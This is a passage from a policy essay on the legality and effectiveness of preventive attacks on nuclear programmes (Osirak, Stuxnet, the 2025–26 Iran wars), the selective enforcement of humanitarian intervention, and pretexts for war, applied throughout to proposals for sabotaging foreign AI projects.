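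After the raid, Saddam Hussein gave the nuclear centre where the reactor had stood ten times the scientists and money, according to West Point's Modern War Institute. Without the reactor, his scientists had to enrich uranium instead, which was slower and harder. Even so, Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability when the Gulf War interrupted its work in 1991.

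The raid's defenders can reply that the harder route slowed Iraq down, and that without the delay it might have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. That is possible, but Israel's attack had largely started the bomb programme that it delayed. And if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, the second programme might have continued uninterrupted.

Israel's defenders have a better case in Syria. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the eastern desert that American officials later identified as a reactor built with North Korean help. Syria never rebuilt it, and Islamic State later overran the area. Few governments protested. Syria did not want to admit what it had been building, and Israel did not acknowledge the raid until 2018. In *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (Articles of War, 2025), the military lawyer Terry Gill warns against treating this silence as evidence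 that the law had changed, since even Israel had not claimed a new right to use force.

### The sabotage nobody had to justify

Engineers enrich uranium for power stations or bombs by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which concentrate the part that sustains a chain reaction. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious code that someone had smuggled into Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It made the centrifuges spin too fast and then far too slowly, while showing operators recordings of normal readings. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally admitted responsibility.

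Stuxnet probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. Obama administration officials estimated that it delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Other experts thought the delay was much shorter, since Iran replaced the machines within months and its output of enriched uranium kept rising. The code also spread beyond its target and infected some 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran.

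A group of legal experts convened by a NATO-accredited research centre agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it amounted to an armed attack. No government had to answer that question, because the attackers sent no letter to the Security Council and Iran, which preferred to play down the damage, did not press a case there. The attack killed nobody and did not lead to a war.

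Stuxnet is the closest precedent for what Hendrycks and colleagues propose, and its supporters can fairly say it was far less harmful than an air raid. But because it was secret, the attackers never had to show that Iran was close to a bomb or that diplomacy had failed. The effects of sabotage are also not always so limited. In April 2021, two days after an explosion at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israel, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent. It had not previously enriched beyond 20 per cent, and a bomb typically uses uranium enriched to about 90 per cent.

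### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, bombing nuclear and missile sites and killing military commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States joined the attack and struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The fighting lasted twelve days and killed about 1,000 people in Iran and some 30 in Israel.

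Israel's ambassador to the UN conceded much of the legal argument by calling the attack a "preventative strike", as quoted in The ICIR's *Are Israel’s actions in Iran illegal?* Five days into the war, Israel claimed an "existential and imminent threat" in a letter to the Council, but Just Security observed that the letter did not mention Article 51 or expressly invoke self-defence.

Tsagourias still thought the attack lawful. He cited Iran's attacks through allied militias, its leaders' calls to eliminate Israel, and an April statement by Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, that Iran was months, not years, from a weapon. Grossi had added that Iran did not have one, and American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. Iran had most of the materials for a weapon but, on the public evidence, had neither built one nor decided to use one. Gill adds that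 Iran and the United States were still negotiating when the attack began, so Israel had not exhausted the alternatives.

Other governments were less united than in 1981. The United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Saudi Arabia condemned Israel, while France and Germany reaffirmed its right to defend itself, according to Just Security. The Council adopted no resolution condemning the strikes, and the United States could have vetoed one. President Emmanuel Macron of France said he shared the aim of the later American strikes but saw no legal basis for them. The response suggests that some Western governments had become more tolerant of such attacks, but they were still far from generally accepted.

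President Trump said that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment plants. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the attack had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. The damage to the plants was severe, but nobody could establish what had happened to the 440.9 kilograms of uranium that Iran had already enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Xu (2025) noted in *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* that inspectors still could not verify the stockpile in September because Iran had kept them out of key sites.

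The attack also prevented an inspection. Iran had told the IAEA on 12 June about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began.

### The 2026 war

On 28 February 2026, eight months after their first attack, the United States and Israel again struck targets across Iran, this time killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump had just told Congress that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme. He and his officials also spoke of regime change and of the protesters whom Iranian forces had killed in January. Hours before the strikes, Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating between Washington and Tehran, had said that Iran had agreed never to hold material that could make a bomb.

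The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, argued that the war continued a decades-old conflict and was also self-defence on behalf of the United States and Israel. On this argument, a state already at war need not show that a new attack is imminent. Milanovic told Middle East Eye that no Iranian attack was imminent "even on the broadest possible understanding". The UN Secretary-General and many governments condemned the strikes. The Security Council condemned Iran's retaliation against Gulf states but not the attack that provoked it. A government that attacked a Chinese AI project could not easily use Rubinstein's argument, because the United States and China are not at war.

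Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases and Gulf states and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis. The two sides signed a memorandum to end the war in June, but the ceasefire collapsed in July. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 7 December that talks had stalled, both sides were still exchanging strikes, and the United States was enforcing a naval blockade. The Pentagon said it had spent $48.3 billion on the war by November.

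Inspectors now know less about Iran's nuclear material than they did before the bombing. The IAEA's figure of 440.9 kilograms still dates from 13 June 2025, and the agency cannot establish how much uranium is left, in what form or where, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). In September Grossi told the agency's board that this gap was a "serious proliferation concern" (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* describes the agency as "completely blind"). In a confidential report on 13 November, described in Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA admitted that it did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, Grossi has since said that Iran will let inspectors return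 only as part of a wider agreement.

Iran may be unable to build a weapon from what remains of its nuclear program. Its enrichment plants are in ruins, many of its scientists are dead, and its government has a blockade to deal with. Supporters of the attacks can reasonably count this as a delay. But outsiders can no longer check how long it will last, and Iran's leaders have more reason than before to want a bomb.

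### Do such attacks work?

The American political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compared 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found some evidence that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Attacks during a war were less effective, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. When the Gulf War began in 1991, American planners had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list. UN inspectors later found more than twenty and dismantled most of the programme.

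The study also found a conflict between success and legality. The attacks that delayed a programme came well before the target was close to a weapon, when international law gives an attacker the least support. Once the threat was near enough for a plausible claim of self-defence, the programme was usually too advanced or too well protected for bombing to delay it much.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how much the target country already knows. A country with a few imported machines may find it too expensive to rebuild, or may be unable to buy replacements. If a country has nearly mastered the technology, an attack might either slow its program or speed it up. A country that has mastered it can rebuild quickly, and an attack may persuade undecided leaders to build the weapon. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to support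 a much stronger claim. In 2011 she named Iran as a country where an attack could speed up the acquisition of a bomb.

Applied to AI, her hypothesis supports force only against weak states, since the United States and China could both rebuild. An attack on either might also settle an internal argument in favour of racing, because officials who had favoured caution would have to explain why the country should stay vulnerable to an enemy that had just bombed it.

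Negotiated limits also have a poor record, because they last only while governments keep to them. Under its 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium out of the country and let inspectors monitor the rest. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits after Trump withdrew from it in 2018, but outsiders knew where the uranium was while the agreement lasted.

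### When would leaders be tempted?

Political scientists often explain preventive war as the result of promises that can't be enforced. A rising state may sincerely promise not to abuse its future power, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is stronger, so a declining state may prefer to fight while it still can. It is more tempted to attack when it expects a larger and faster shift in power, and when its leaders are more confident that an attack would prevent the shift without unbearable losses.

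In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) built a framework of such variables and applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They worked through three scenarios and judged preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

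This judgement is based on scenarios, because no such war has happened, and it concerns war rather than covert sabotage. If it is right, the most likely attacker is a country that already has the technology and wants to keep others from getting it. That country could still claim to be protecting humanity from a careless newcomer, but not to be resisting domination, because victory would leave it dominant. The finding also weakens the case for deterrence by sabotage, which depends on the lagging state being willing to attack the leader.

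### Could the threat of sabotage deter?

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that rivals will never need to carry out their threats. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threats would be clear or credible enough. They argue that nuclear deterrence works because a launch is unmistakable, other states can see it coming, and retaliation is almost certain to succeed, but that none of these conditions clearly holds for AI.

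The first difficulty is that a dangerous AI project may be hard to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects need data centres so large and hot that governments cannot easily put them underground, but Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers may learn to spread training across many sites or conceal it. Even if a data centre is visible, outsiders may be unable to judge how dangerous the system inside is. Despite decades of experience and legal rights of inspection, the IAEA still cannot find an enrichment plant whose existence Iran declared. Spies might do better, but a government acting on their reports could show little of its evidence to anyone else.

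The critics also doubt that rivals could agree on a red line that would trigger sabotage, because capabilities may improve in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI systems designing their successors without human help would be a recognizable line, and that deterrence can work without precise ones. They point out that nobody knows exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response, and that no rival has tested the limit. They add that the law often relies on vague words such as "reasonable".

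The power-grid example is a good one, because vagueness can make a cautious government stay well short of a red line. The legal comparison is weaker. A vague law is tolerable because a court decides what it means, but each rival would interpret a vague red line for itself and act on that interpretation. A government that wanted to comply would not know how much research it had to give up.

Sabotage might also achieve little. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. On that reasoning, even a one-in-ten chance of escaping sabotage would make it worth continuing. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also thought sabotage would do too little harm to a determined rival. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild or move its training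 elsewhere.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined government might race anyway, but argue that the threat would still slow it down by forcing it to spend heavily on protection and pushing it towards less alarming methods. This is plausible, since a government might not want to risk losing a data centre worth billions. But slowing a government down achieves less than deterring it, and a delay helps only if somebody uses the time to reach an agreement.

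They also think that if a rival fortified its project and refused to negotiate, that would be "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions, and others could then consider "sober next steps". The nuclear record is a reason to doubt that inference. Iraq hid its programme after Osirak, and Iran shut inspectors out of the sites its enemies had bombed. Both had something to hide, but a country with purely peaceful aims would also protect its equipment from neighbours who had threatened to destroy it.

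A more recent RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026), recommends this kind of protection. It argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win or slow the AI race. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when missiles that could survive a first strike gave both sides less reason to fire in a panic. If each side expected to withstand whatever the other's AI could do, it would have less reason to attack early. But the strategy does little about loss of control, since a system that escaped its makers would threaten every country, however resilient. It also conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable.

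The most serious objection to threatening sabotage is the risk of escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war, which would make their threat of sabotage empty. If they attacked anyway, they could start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja say such dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce them. They are right that rivals might attack each other even without a theory of deterrence. But a government that has publicly promised to sabotage a project may feel bound to do so when it would otherwise have hesitated.

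One paper compared its scheme to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. Five months later, those efforts became a regional war with Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. Iran has since warned that if full-scale fighting resumes, its targets will include AI data centres.

States have usually been more careful with stronger opponents. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and a North Korean reactor in 1994, but decided against it both times. In peacetime, governments have bombed only Iraq, Syria and Iran to stop them from getting nuclear weapons. All three had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and none could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

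## Does selective enforcement make an intervention illegitimate?

Critics of humanitarian intervention have long complained that it is used against weak states but not against powerful ones or their allies. They call this selectivity, meaning action against some violators but not others in similar cases.

In *The issue of selectivity*, Dobos (2011) distinguishes two complaints about selective intervention. The first is that some victims get no help. In the early 1990s Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then UN Secretary-General, protested that the world was helping Bosnians and neglecting Somalis, but he did not want the Bosnians to get less. The second complaint is that neglect elsewhere counts against the intervention that does take place. If that is right, an otherwise justified attack on an AI project could be illegitimate because of what the attacker tolerates elsewhere.

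### Which crises draw action?

Binder (2015), in *Paths to intervention*, studied 31 humanitarian crises between 1991 and 2004, all at least as severe as Kosovo, to find out when the Security Council responded with coercion, meaning economic sanctions, peacekeepers with a mandate to fight, or military intervention. He scored each crisis from 0 to 1 on five conditions: the extent of the suffering, the effects on neighbouring countries, the target's power to resist, earlier involvement by international institutions, and media attention. He then used fuzzy-set analysis to identify which combinations of conditions reliably went with a strong or a weak response.

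The Council used coercion in 13 of the 31 crises. In 11 of those 13, many people were suffering, international institutions were already heavily involved, and either the crisis was spilling across borders or the target was weak. No single condition was enough. Northern Uganda was a weak target with enormous suffering, but the UN sent only humanitarian aid.

Every main combination of factors that explains a weak response includes the target's power to resist. By Binder's scores, the Council used coercion in 11 of the 15 crises where the target had little power to resist, but in only 2 of the 16 where it had a lot (northern Iraq and Kosovo). Russia's wars in Chechnya led only to humanitarian aid. The Council did nothing about Kashmir or Turkey's war with Kurdish rebels.

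These scores are generous to the Council. The UN's response in Rwanda gets the highest score, even though the Council authorized a French-led force only after most of the victims were dead. Binder also warns that his method cannot replace research into causes. Strong states can keep international institutions out, for example, so "earlier involvement" may partly be another measure of power.

Hehir (2013), in *The Permanence of Inconsistency*, expected selective enforcement to last because the Security Council's permanent members follow their interests and can veto whatever conflicts with them. He saw Libya as one of the occasional cases when those interests coincided with humanitarian need. In The India Forum's *The Empty Slogan of 'Never Again'* (2024), he called the "case-by-case" wording of the 2005 agreement an admission that the Council would not act consistently. He wrote that Russia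 has since protected Syria, as China has protected Myanmar and the United States has protected Israel. But he also pointed out that Rwanda went without a rescue because no state was willing to attempt one, not because of a veto. Abolishing the veto would therefore not end selectivity.

Recent cases fit his argument. *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026) lists several vetoes of resolutions for a ceasefire in Gaza, most of them cast by the United States. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect describes Israel's conduct there as genocide, which Israel denies, and accuses other states of shielding it. In November 2024 the other fourteen Council members supported a draft resolution to halt the fighting in Sudan, but Russia vetoed it. That war has displaced eleven million people, according to *The Judge Who Armed the War* (Bhattacharjee,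 2026).

In Myanmar, an army campaign in 2016 and 2017 drove more than 700,000 people, mostly Rohingya Muslims, into Bangladesh. According to *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026), the International Court of Justice ruled on 19 November 2026 that Myanmar had violated the Genocide Convention, the first time it had condemned a state for genocide. The Security Council has never authorized force to protect the Rohingya. The draft resolutions that permanent members blocked on Gaza and Sudan would not have sent in troops either, and proposed far milder measures.

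### Unfair, insincere or corrosive?

People who object to selective enforcement may mean that it is unfair to the target, shows that the stated motive is false, or destroys the rule's authority. Defenders of intervention usually reply that failing to rescue everyone is no reason to rescue no one. They add that the cases are not alike, because intervening in some of them would do more harm than good.

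A government that is killing its own people has a weak case when it complains of unfair treatment. Yugoslavia could point out that NATO was not bombing Turkey, a NATO member, for its treatment of the Kurds. But that gave Milošević no right to be left alone, and the Kosovo Albanians' claim to protection was far stronger than his claim to equal treatment.

An intervener still needs a reason for its choice of cases. The American lawyer Lea Brilmayer compares it to a police force, which cannot enforce every law but may not decide whom to arrest on a whim or for its own benefit. *What's the Matter with Selective Intervention?* (Brilmayer, 1995) argues that a state may choose among cases if it starts with those where intervention is most strongly justified. The strength of the justification depends on how grave the harm is, whether force is likely to help, how certain it is who is in the wrong,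 and whether the damage would be out of proportion. The state may stop when its resources run out. But if it once spent heavily on a war that also suited its interests, it can't claim that it lacks the resources for an equally strong case that doesn't.

By this test it was right not to attack Russia over Chechnya, because that could have started a nuclear war. But prudence always protects strong states, so a principled intervener and a cynical one will often bomb the same countries. They are easier to tell apart by what they do short of war. Crossley (2020), in *Consistency, Protection, Responsibility*, argues that governments now have so many other measures, including diplomacy, sanctions and relief, that acting prudently no longer means acting selectively. The risk of nuclear war is a good reason not to invade a country, but it does not explain a veto on a ceasefire resolution. Binder's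 measure of power combines the size of a state's army with the protection of powerful allies, so his results cannot show how much of the Council's selectivity was prudence and how much was favouritism.

Selectivity is also weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems. Brilmayer treats motive as a separate question, since a state can do the right thing for a bad reason, and critics could question its motives even if there had only ever been one crisis. Writing about Libya in *Theses on Consistency and Intervention*, the British political theorist Chris Brown granted that oil and the country's closeness to Europe helped to explain why governments acted there and not in Côte d'Ivoire, but he thought these were legitimate reasons that could support a genuine wish to prevent a massacre. Binder's findings point to such mixed motives. Severe suffering was part of both combinations of factors that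 led to coercion, but it was never enough by itself.

The damage that selective enforcement does to the rule itself is harder to dismiss. Brilmayer observes that states accept most international rules on the understanding that others must follow them too. No government would knowingly accept a rule that a powerful state could enforce only when it liked, so selective enforcement of such a rule may be worse than none. But human rights do not depend on a bargain between governments, and if the only aim is to prevent abuses, enforcement that prevents some of them is better than no enforcement.

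Crossley replies that moral rules also weaken when governments apply them unequally, as the bans on torture and assassination did during the "war on terror". Brilmayer had considered a version of this objection. She accepted that selectivity breeds cynicism, but doubted that this would lead abusive governments to commit more crimes than they would if nobody ever intervened. She is probably right about the abusers. But intervention also needs the support of governments that vote in the UN and contribute troops, and their cynicism makes that support harder to get. IPS's *A Growing Gap between Principle and Implementation* (2025) reports that when UN members debated the responsibility to protect on its twentieth anniversary, they largely criticized the inconsistency and hypocrisy of states that had ignored it.

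### When rescuing some may save nobody

The argument that it is better to rescue some people than none assumes that the harms are separate. Kosovo's Albanians could go home whether or not anyone helped the Chechens. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone wherever it was built, so destroying one project might save no one if another, most likely an American or Chinese one, built it instead.

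Suppose that an American project and a Chinese one each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a smaller project in a weak state has a 2 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 20.6 per cent. Destroying the weak state's project would lower it to 19 per cent. When the catastrophe is human extinction, a reduction of 1.6 percentage points matters a great deal. But the attacker would have to justify killing people and breaking the law by that reduction, not by the whole danger. Its case would be stronger if the weak state's project were the most reckless of the three, which is possible if that state had rejected every safety rule.

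If the fear is domination, selective enforcement makes the danger worse, because it eliminates newcomers and leaves the leading states with fewer competitors.

Prudence is also a weaker justification for selective enforcement in the case of AI. Outsiders did not intervene in Chechnya because they could not stop Russia without risking a terrible war, but the American and Chinese governments can each shut down the projects on their own territory without fighting anyone.

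### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is good evidence that states will accept an openly unequal rule, since nearly every country has joined it. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, some assurance that their neighbours are not building bombs, and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

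More than fifty years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes still have their weapons, and many other members think they have broken their promise to pursue disarmament. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. States have bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran, which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to stop them from building nuclear weapons. No state did this in peacetime to India, Israel or Pakistan, which never joined and built their own. A government deciding whether to sign an AI treaty may well notice this.

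An AI treaty that exempted the leading states, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does, would be harder to defend. Fewer nuclear-armed states plausibly means less risk of nuclear war, even if five states keep their arsenals. But if nobody can control superintelligence, exempting the United States and China would exempt the projects most likely to cause the disaster. If control is possible, the exemption would give those two governments the dominance that other states fear.

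A fairer treaty would ban dangerous AI development everywhere and treat states unequally only in enforcement. The great powers would inspect one another's data centres and settle disputes by negotiation, while a weak state that persistently defied the ban might face force. This would still be a double standard, because nobody would bomb the United States or China for cheating. But prudence could justify it if inspections in those two countries were at least as strict as anywhere else.

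That would still not justify attacking a country outside the treaty, which has not agreed to any of this. Supporters of force could argue that the duty not to endanger all of humanity, like the duty to respect human rights, binds every state regardless of consent. But Brilmayer points out that a remedy needs its own justification, separate from that of the rule it enforces. The duty alone would not entitle treaty members to bomb a state for neglecting it.

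### Must the enforcer stop first?

A government might want to destroy an AI project abroad while similar work continues at home. That is hypocritical, but the intervention could still be right. If one armed robber stops another from shooting a shopkeeper, the shopkeeper's life is no less worth saving.

A better objection is that such an attack would not be a last resort unless the attacker had first offered to halt the same work at home. A government that refused to stop alone might agree to stop along with everyone else.

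The attacker might answer that its own project is safer. If true, that would be a relevant difference, but other governments would have no reason to take its word for it. The attacker would have to let outsiders check its safety measures and leave alone any foreign project that met the same standard.

Another possible answer is that stopping first would let a rival take the lead. That is a serious reason not to stop alone, but in the weak-state case the rival that matters is the other great power, and the United States and China could stop together and inspect each other. A legitimate attack on a weak state's project therefore depends on an agreement between them, because without one either country would be bombing a small project while racing to finish a larger one.

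When the Security Council condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, it also called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. That is a precedent for asking a state that attacks another's programme to open its own to inspection, but Israel ignored the call and has never opened its main reactor, at Dimona, to the IAEA.

Deterrence by sabotage is less hypocritical, since it applies to both great powers, but it would restrain them equally only if both projects stopped. If one government wrecked its rival's project and then completed its own, it would have the monopoly it had accused the rival of seeking, and other states could reasonably suspect that monopoly had been its aim.

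## How can a real reason be told from a pretext?

Few governments admit to attacking a rival for their own advantage if they can claim to be preventing a disaster. A pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one. It can be true, as when a ruler really is murdering his people and a neighbour who wants his oil invades, claiming to save them. A false reason is not always a pretext, because the people who give it may believe it. The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 raised both possibilities.

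### Iraq's missing weapons

The United States and Britain said that Iraq had kept chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Their legal case relied on three Security Council resolutions. Resolution 678 of 1990 had authorized force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the area. Resolution 687 set the terms of the ceasefire in 1991 and required Iraq to give up such weapons. In November 2002, Resolution 1441 gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to comply. The two governments argued that Iraq had wasted this opportunity and that the 1990 authorization to use force was therefore back in effect.

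Most international lawyers rejected this argument, because the Council had set the terms of the ceasefire and the response to a breach was the Council's decision. The American ambassador had also assured other members that Resolution 1441 contained no "hidden triggers". Britain's attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, privately advised on 7 March that a further resolution was the safest course. The American and British governments were already seeking one but gave up ten days later because they lacked the votes.

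The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies sent to look for the weapons, reported in 2004 that in 1991 Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme. Saddam Hussein had hoped to start again once sanctions were lifted.

The claims about Iraq's weapons were false, but many of the people who made them were probably sincere. Intelligence agencies in countries that opposed the war had also suspected Iraq of hiding weapons, and American troops carried suits to protect against gas. But officials could have believed the claims and still gone to war for other reasons. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told *Vanity Fair* in May 2003 that officials had settled on the weapons as the core reason because everyone in the government could agree on it. He also mentioned the regime's treatment of Iraqis, but said this alone would not have justified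 risking American lives on such a scale.

When no weapons turned up, the Bush administration relied more on Saddam's cruelty to justify the war. *War in Iraq* (Roth, 2004), by the director of Human Rights Watch, examines whether the invasion could count as a humanitarian intervention. Roth first asked whether mass killing was under way or about to begin. He estimated that the government had killed or "disappeared" some 250,000 Iraqis in 25 years, and thought intervention could have been justified in 1988, when it slaughtered about 100,000 Kurds. By March 2003 the killing had subsided, and he did not accept war as a punishment for past crimes.

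Roth also asked whether a humanitarian purpose had been dominant, though he did not expect it to be the only one. He argued that there would have been no war if Saddam had already fallen and someone had dealt with the weapons, however cruel the next government was. The preparations also suggested that the humanitarian purpose was not dominant. The army's chief of staff had predicted that the operation would need several hundred thousand troops, but the Pentagon sent about 150,000, few of them trained in policing, and they could not stop the looting. The administration also opposed an international court for Saddam's officials, apparently because it disliked the International Criminal Court.

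The thought experiment is more convincing than the troop numbers, because a sincere rescuer can also plan badly. Roth himself attributes the troop shortage partly to wishful thinking.

### Russia's rescues

Russia has described three military operations against its neighbours as protecting people from atrocities. In August 2008 Georgian forces shelled Tskhinvali, the capital of the breakaway region of South Ossetia, and Russia invaded Georgia. Russian officials accused Georgia of genocide and said 2,000 civilians had died, but Russian investigators later counted 162. An inquiry for the European Union found in 2009 that Georgia's shelling was unlawful but that the genocide claim was unfounded. It accepted that Russia could defend its peacekeepers in the region, but did not accept Russia's advance deep into Georgia. Russia then recognized South Ossetia and Abkhazia, another breakaway region,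 as independent states, citing Western recognition of Kosovo. It still keeps troops in both regions.

In March 2014, President Putin said Russia had to protect Russian speakers in Crimea. The minorities commissioner of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) found no evidence of threats to them, and armed men repeatedly turned OSCE observers back at the edge of the peninsula. Russia annexed Crimea within weeks. Putin said the West had created the precedent in Kosovo, although no NATO country had annexed Kosovo.

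When Putin announced the full invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, he said its purpose was to protect people in the country's eastern Donbas region from "abuse and genocide by the Kiev regime for eight years". Fighting there had killed more than 3,000 civilians since 2014, on both sides of the front line, but the UN counted only 25 such deaths in 2021. Russian troops advanced on Kyiv, hundreds of kilometres away, and in September Russia claimed to annex four provinces, two of them outside the Donbas. Gurantz (2024), in a monograph on American strategy before the invasion, describes months of Russian propaganda and covert operations meant to produce a pretext. The United States declassified intelligence to expose some of Russia's claims, in a few cases before Russia had made them.

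Russia's formal legal ground was self-defence, including the defence of two "republics" in the Donbas that it had recognized three days earlier. *The 2022 Russian intervention in Ukraine*, a study of how other states responded, finds that they overwhelmingly rejected this argument. Other governments, too, often talk about human rights when they go to war but rarely rely on them as a legal justification, according to an article in Just Security.

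### The genocide case

Two days after the invasion, Ukraine sued Russia at the International Court of Justice. Both countries had joined the 1948 Genocide Convention, which lets the Court settle disputes about it. Ukraine asked the judges to declare that it had committed no genocide and that Russia could not lawfully act on a false accusation. Russia stayed away from the hearing but denied in writing that the Court had jurisdiction. According to Diakonia's *Ukraine* (2022), Russia argued that the Convention did not apply because its legal justification was self-defence, and the Court replied that Putin had expressly spoken of stopping genocide.

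On 16 March 2022 the Court voted thirteen to two to order Russia to suspend its military operations immediately (*The Court indicates provisional measures*, International Court of Justice, 2022). The judges said they had seen no evidence to support the accusation of genocide, and doubted that the Convention allowed one state to use force in another to stop a genocide. The order was provisional, not a final ruling, and Russia ignored it.

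In February 2024, when deciding how much of the case it could hear, the Court declined by twelve votes to four to rule on whether Russia's invasion had violated the Convention. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 2 February 2024* explains that the Convention obliges states to prevent and punish genocide. A false accusation of genocide, even one made in bad faith, is not a failure to do either, so it would not by itself breach the treaty. The judges added that the duty to prevent genocide does not entitle a state to use force beyond the limits set by other rules. But the Convention gave them no power to enforce those rules.

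The Court therefore did not decide whether Russia had lied or whether the invasion was lawful. It kept only Ukraine's request for a declaration that there is no credible evidence that Ukraine committed genocide. The Court's president, Joan Donoghue, regretted that the judges would examine only Ukraine's conduct. In December 2025 the Court also admitted eight Russian counter-claims, by eleven votes to four (*ICJ's Recent Order in Ukraine v. Russia Genocide Case*, Solomakha, 2026). Russia has until December 2027 to file its next arguments (*International Court of Justice accepts Russia's counterclaim against Ukraine*, Ukrainska Pravda, 2025).

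If Ukraine wins, the judgment will discredit Russia's stated reason, but not until almost six years after the invasion, or later. An AI treaty that obliged states to prevent dangerous projects would have the same gap unless it expressly forbade false claims of danger.

### Could a humanitarian rule restrain aggressors?

Many lawyers oppose a legal right of humanitarian intervention because they expect aggressors to abuse it. Goodman argued in *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War* (2006) that such a right could instead discourage wars fought for hidden motives.

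He began by observing that governments nearly always justify force by some accepted rule. If there were a right of humanitarian intervention, some aggressors who would otherwise claim self-defence or disputed land would present their quarrels as rescues. They would have to persuade their own public that the other government's cruelty was the issue, and officials, voters and the leaders themselves might come to believe it. The leaders would then find it harder to fight for territory or to refuse a settlement that ended the cruelty. They would also have turned the quarrel into a kind that less often leads to war.

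For this last step Goodman relied on studies of military confrontations between states from 1816 to 1992. When a major power confronted a minor one, the probability of war was about 48 per cent if the dispute was over territory and about 12 per cent if it was over who governed a country or how. For the earlier steps he used histories of leaders constrained by their own rhetoric, such as Lord Palmerston, the Victorian statesman, who sometimes felt obliged to act on speeches he did not take literally himself. Goodman also cited polling research that found only small minorities of Americans favoured invading Iraq to save the Iraqis. A president who had offered no other reason might have struggled to win support.

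Goodman called his inferences speculative because the studies did not count humanitarian disputes separately. Disputes over territory may also lead to war more often because governments care more about territory, and an aggressor who gives a different reason for wanting it still cares just as much. The studies classified disputes by what states openly demanded, which supports his argument, but most of those demands were probably sincere rather than pretexts.

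Ukraine is an imperfect test of the theory, since no humanitarian exception existed and Russia's formal claim was self-defence. But Putin had publicly said that he was protecting people in the Donbas, and saying so did not confine his army to the Donbas. His government controlled television and imprisoned critics, so few Russians could challenge its account of events there. Accusing Ukraine's government of genocide may also have made peace harder, because a leader cannot easily compromise with a government he has accused of that. Palmerston's speeches made concessions harder too. Such rhetoric can commit a leader to war as well as restrain him. Goodman's mechanism probably works best where people can check whether the victims exist and whether the war is helping them.

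If an American president said that a Chinese AI project could kill everyone, the president would face questions about similar projects in California. This is the kind of restraint Goodman has in mind. Voters would find it much harder to check the claim about China.

### Does the motive matter?

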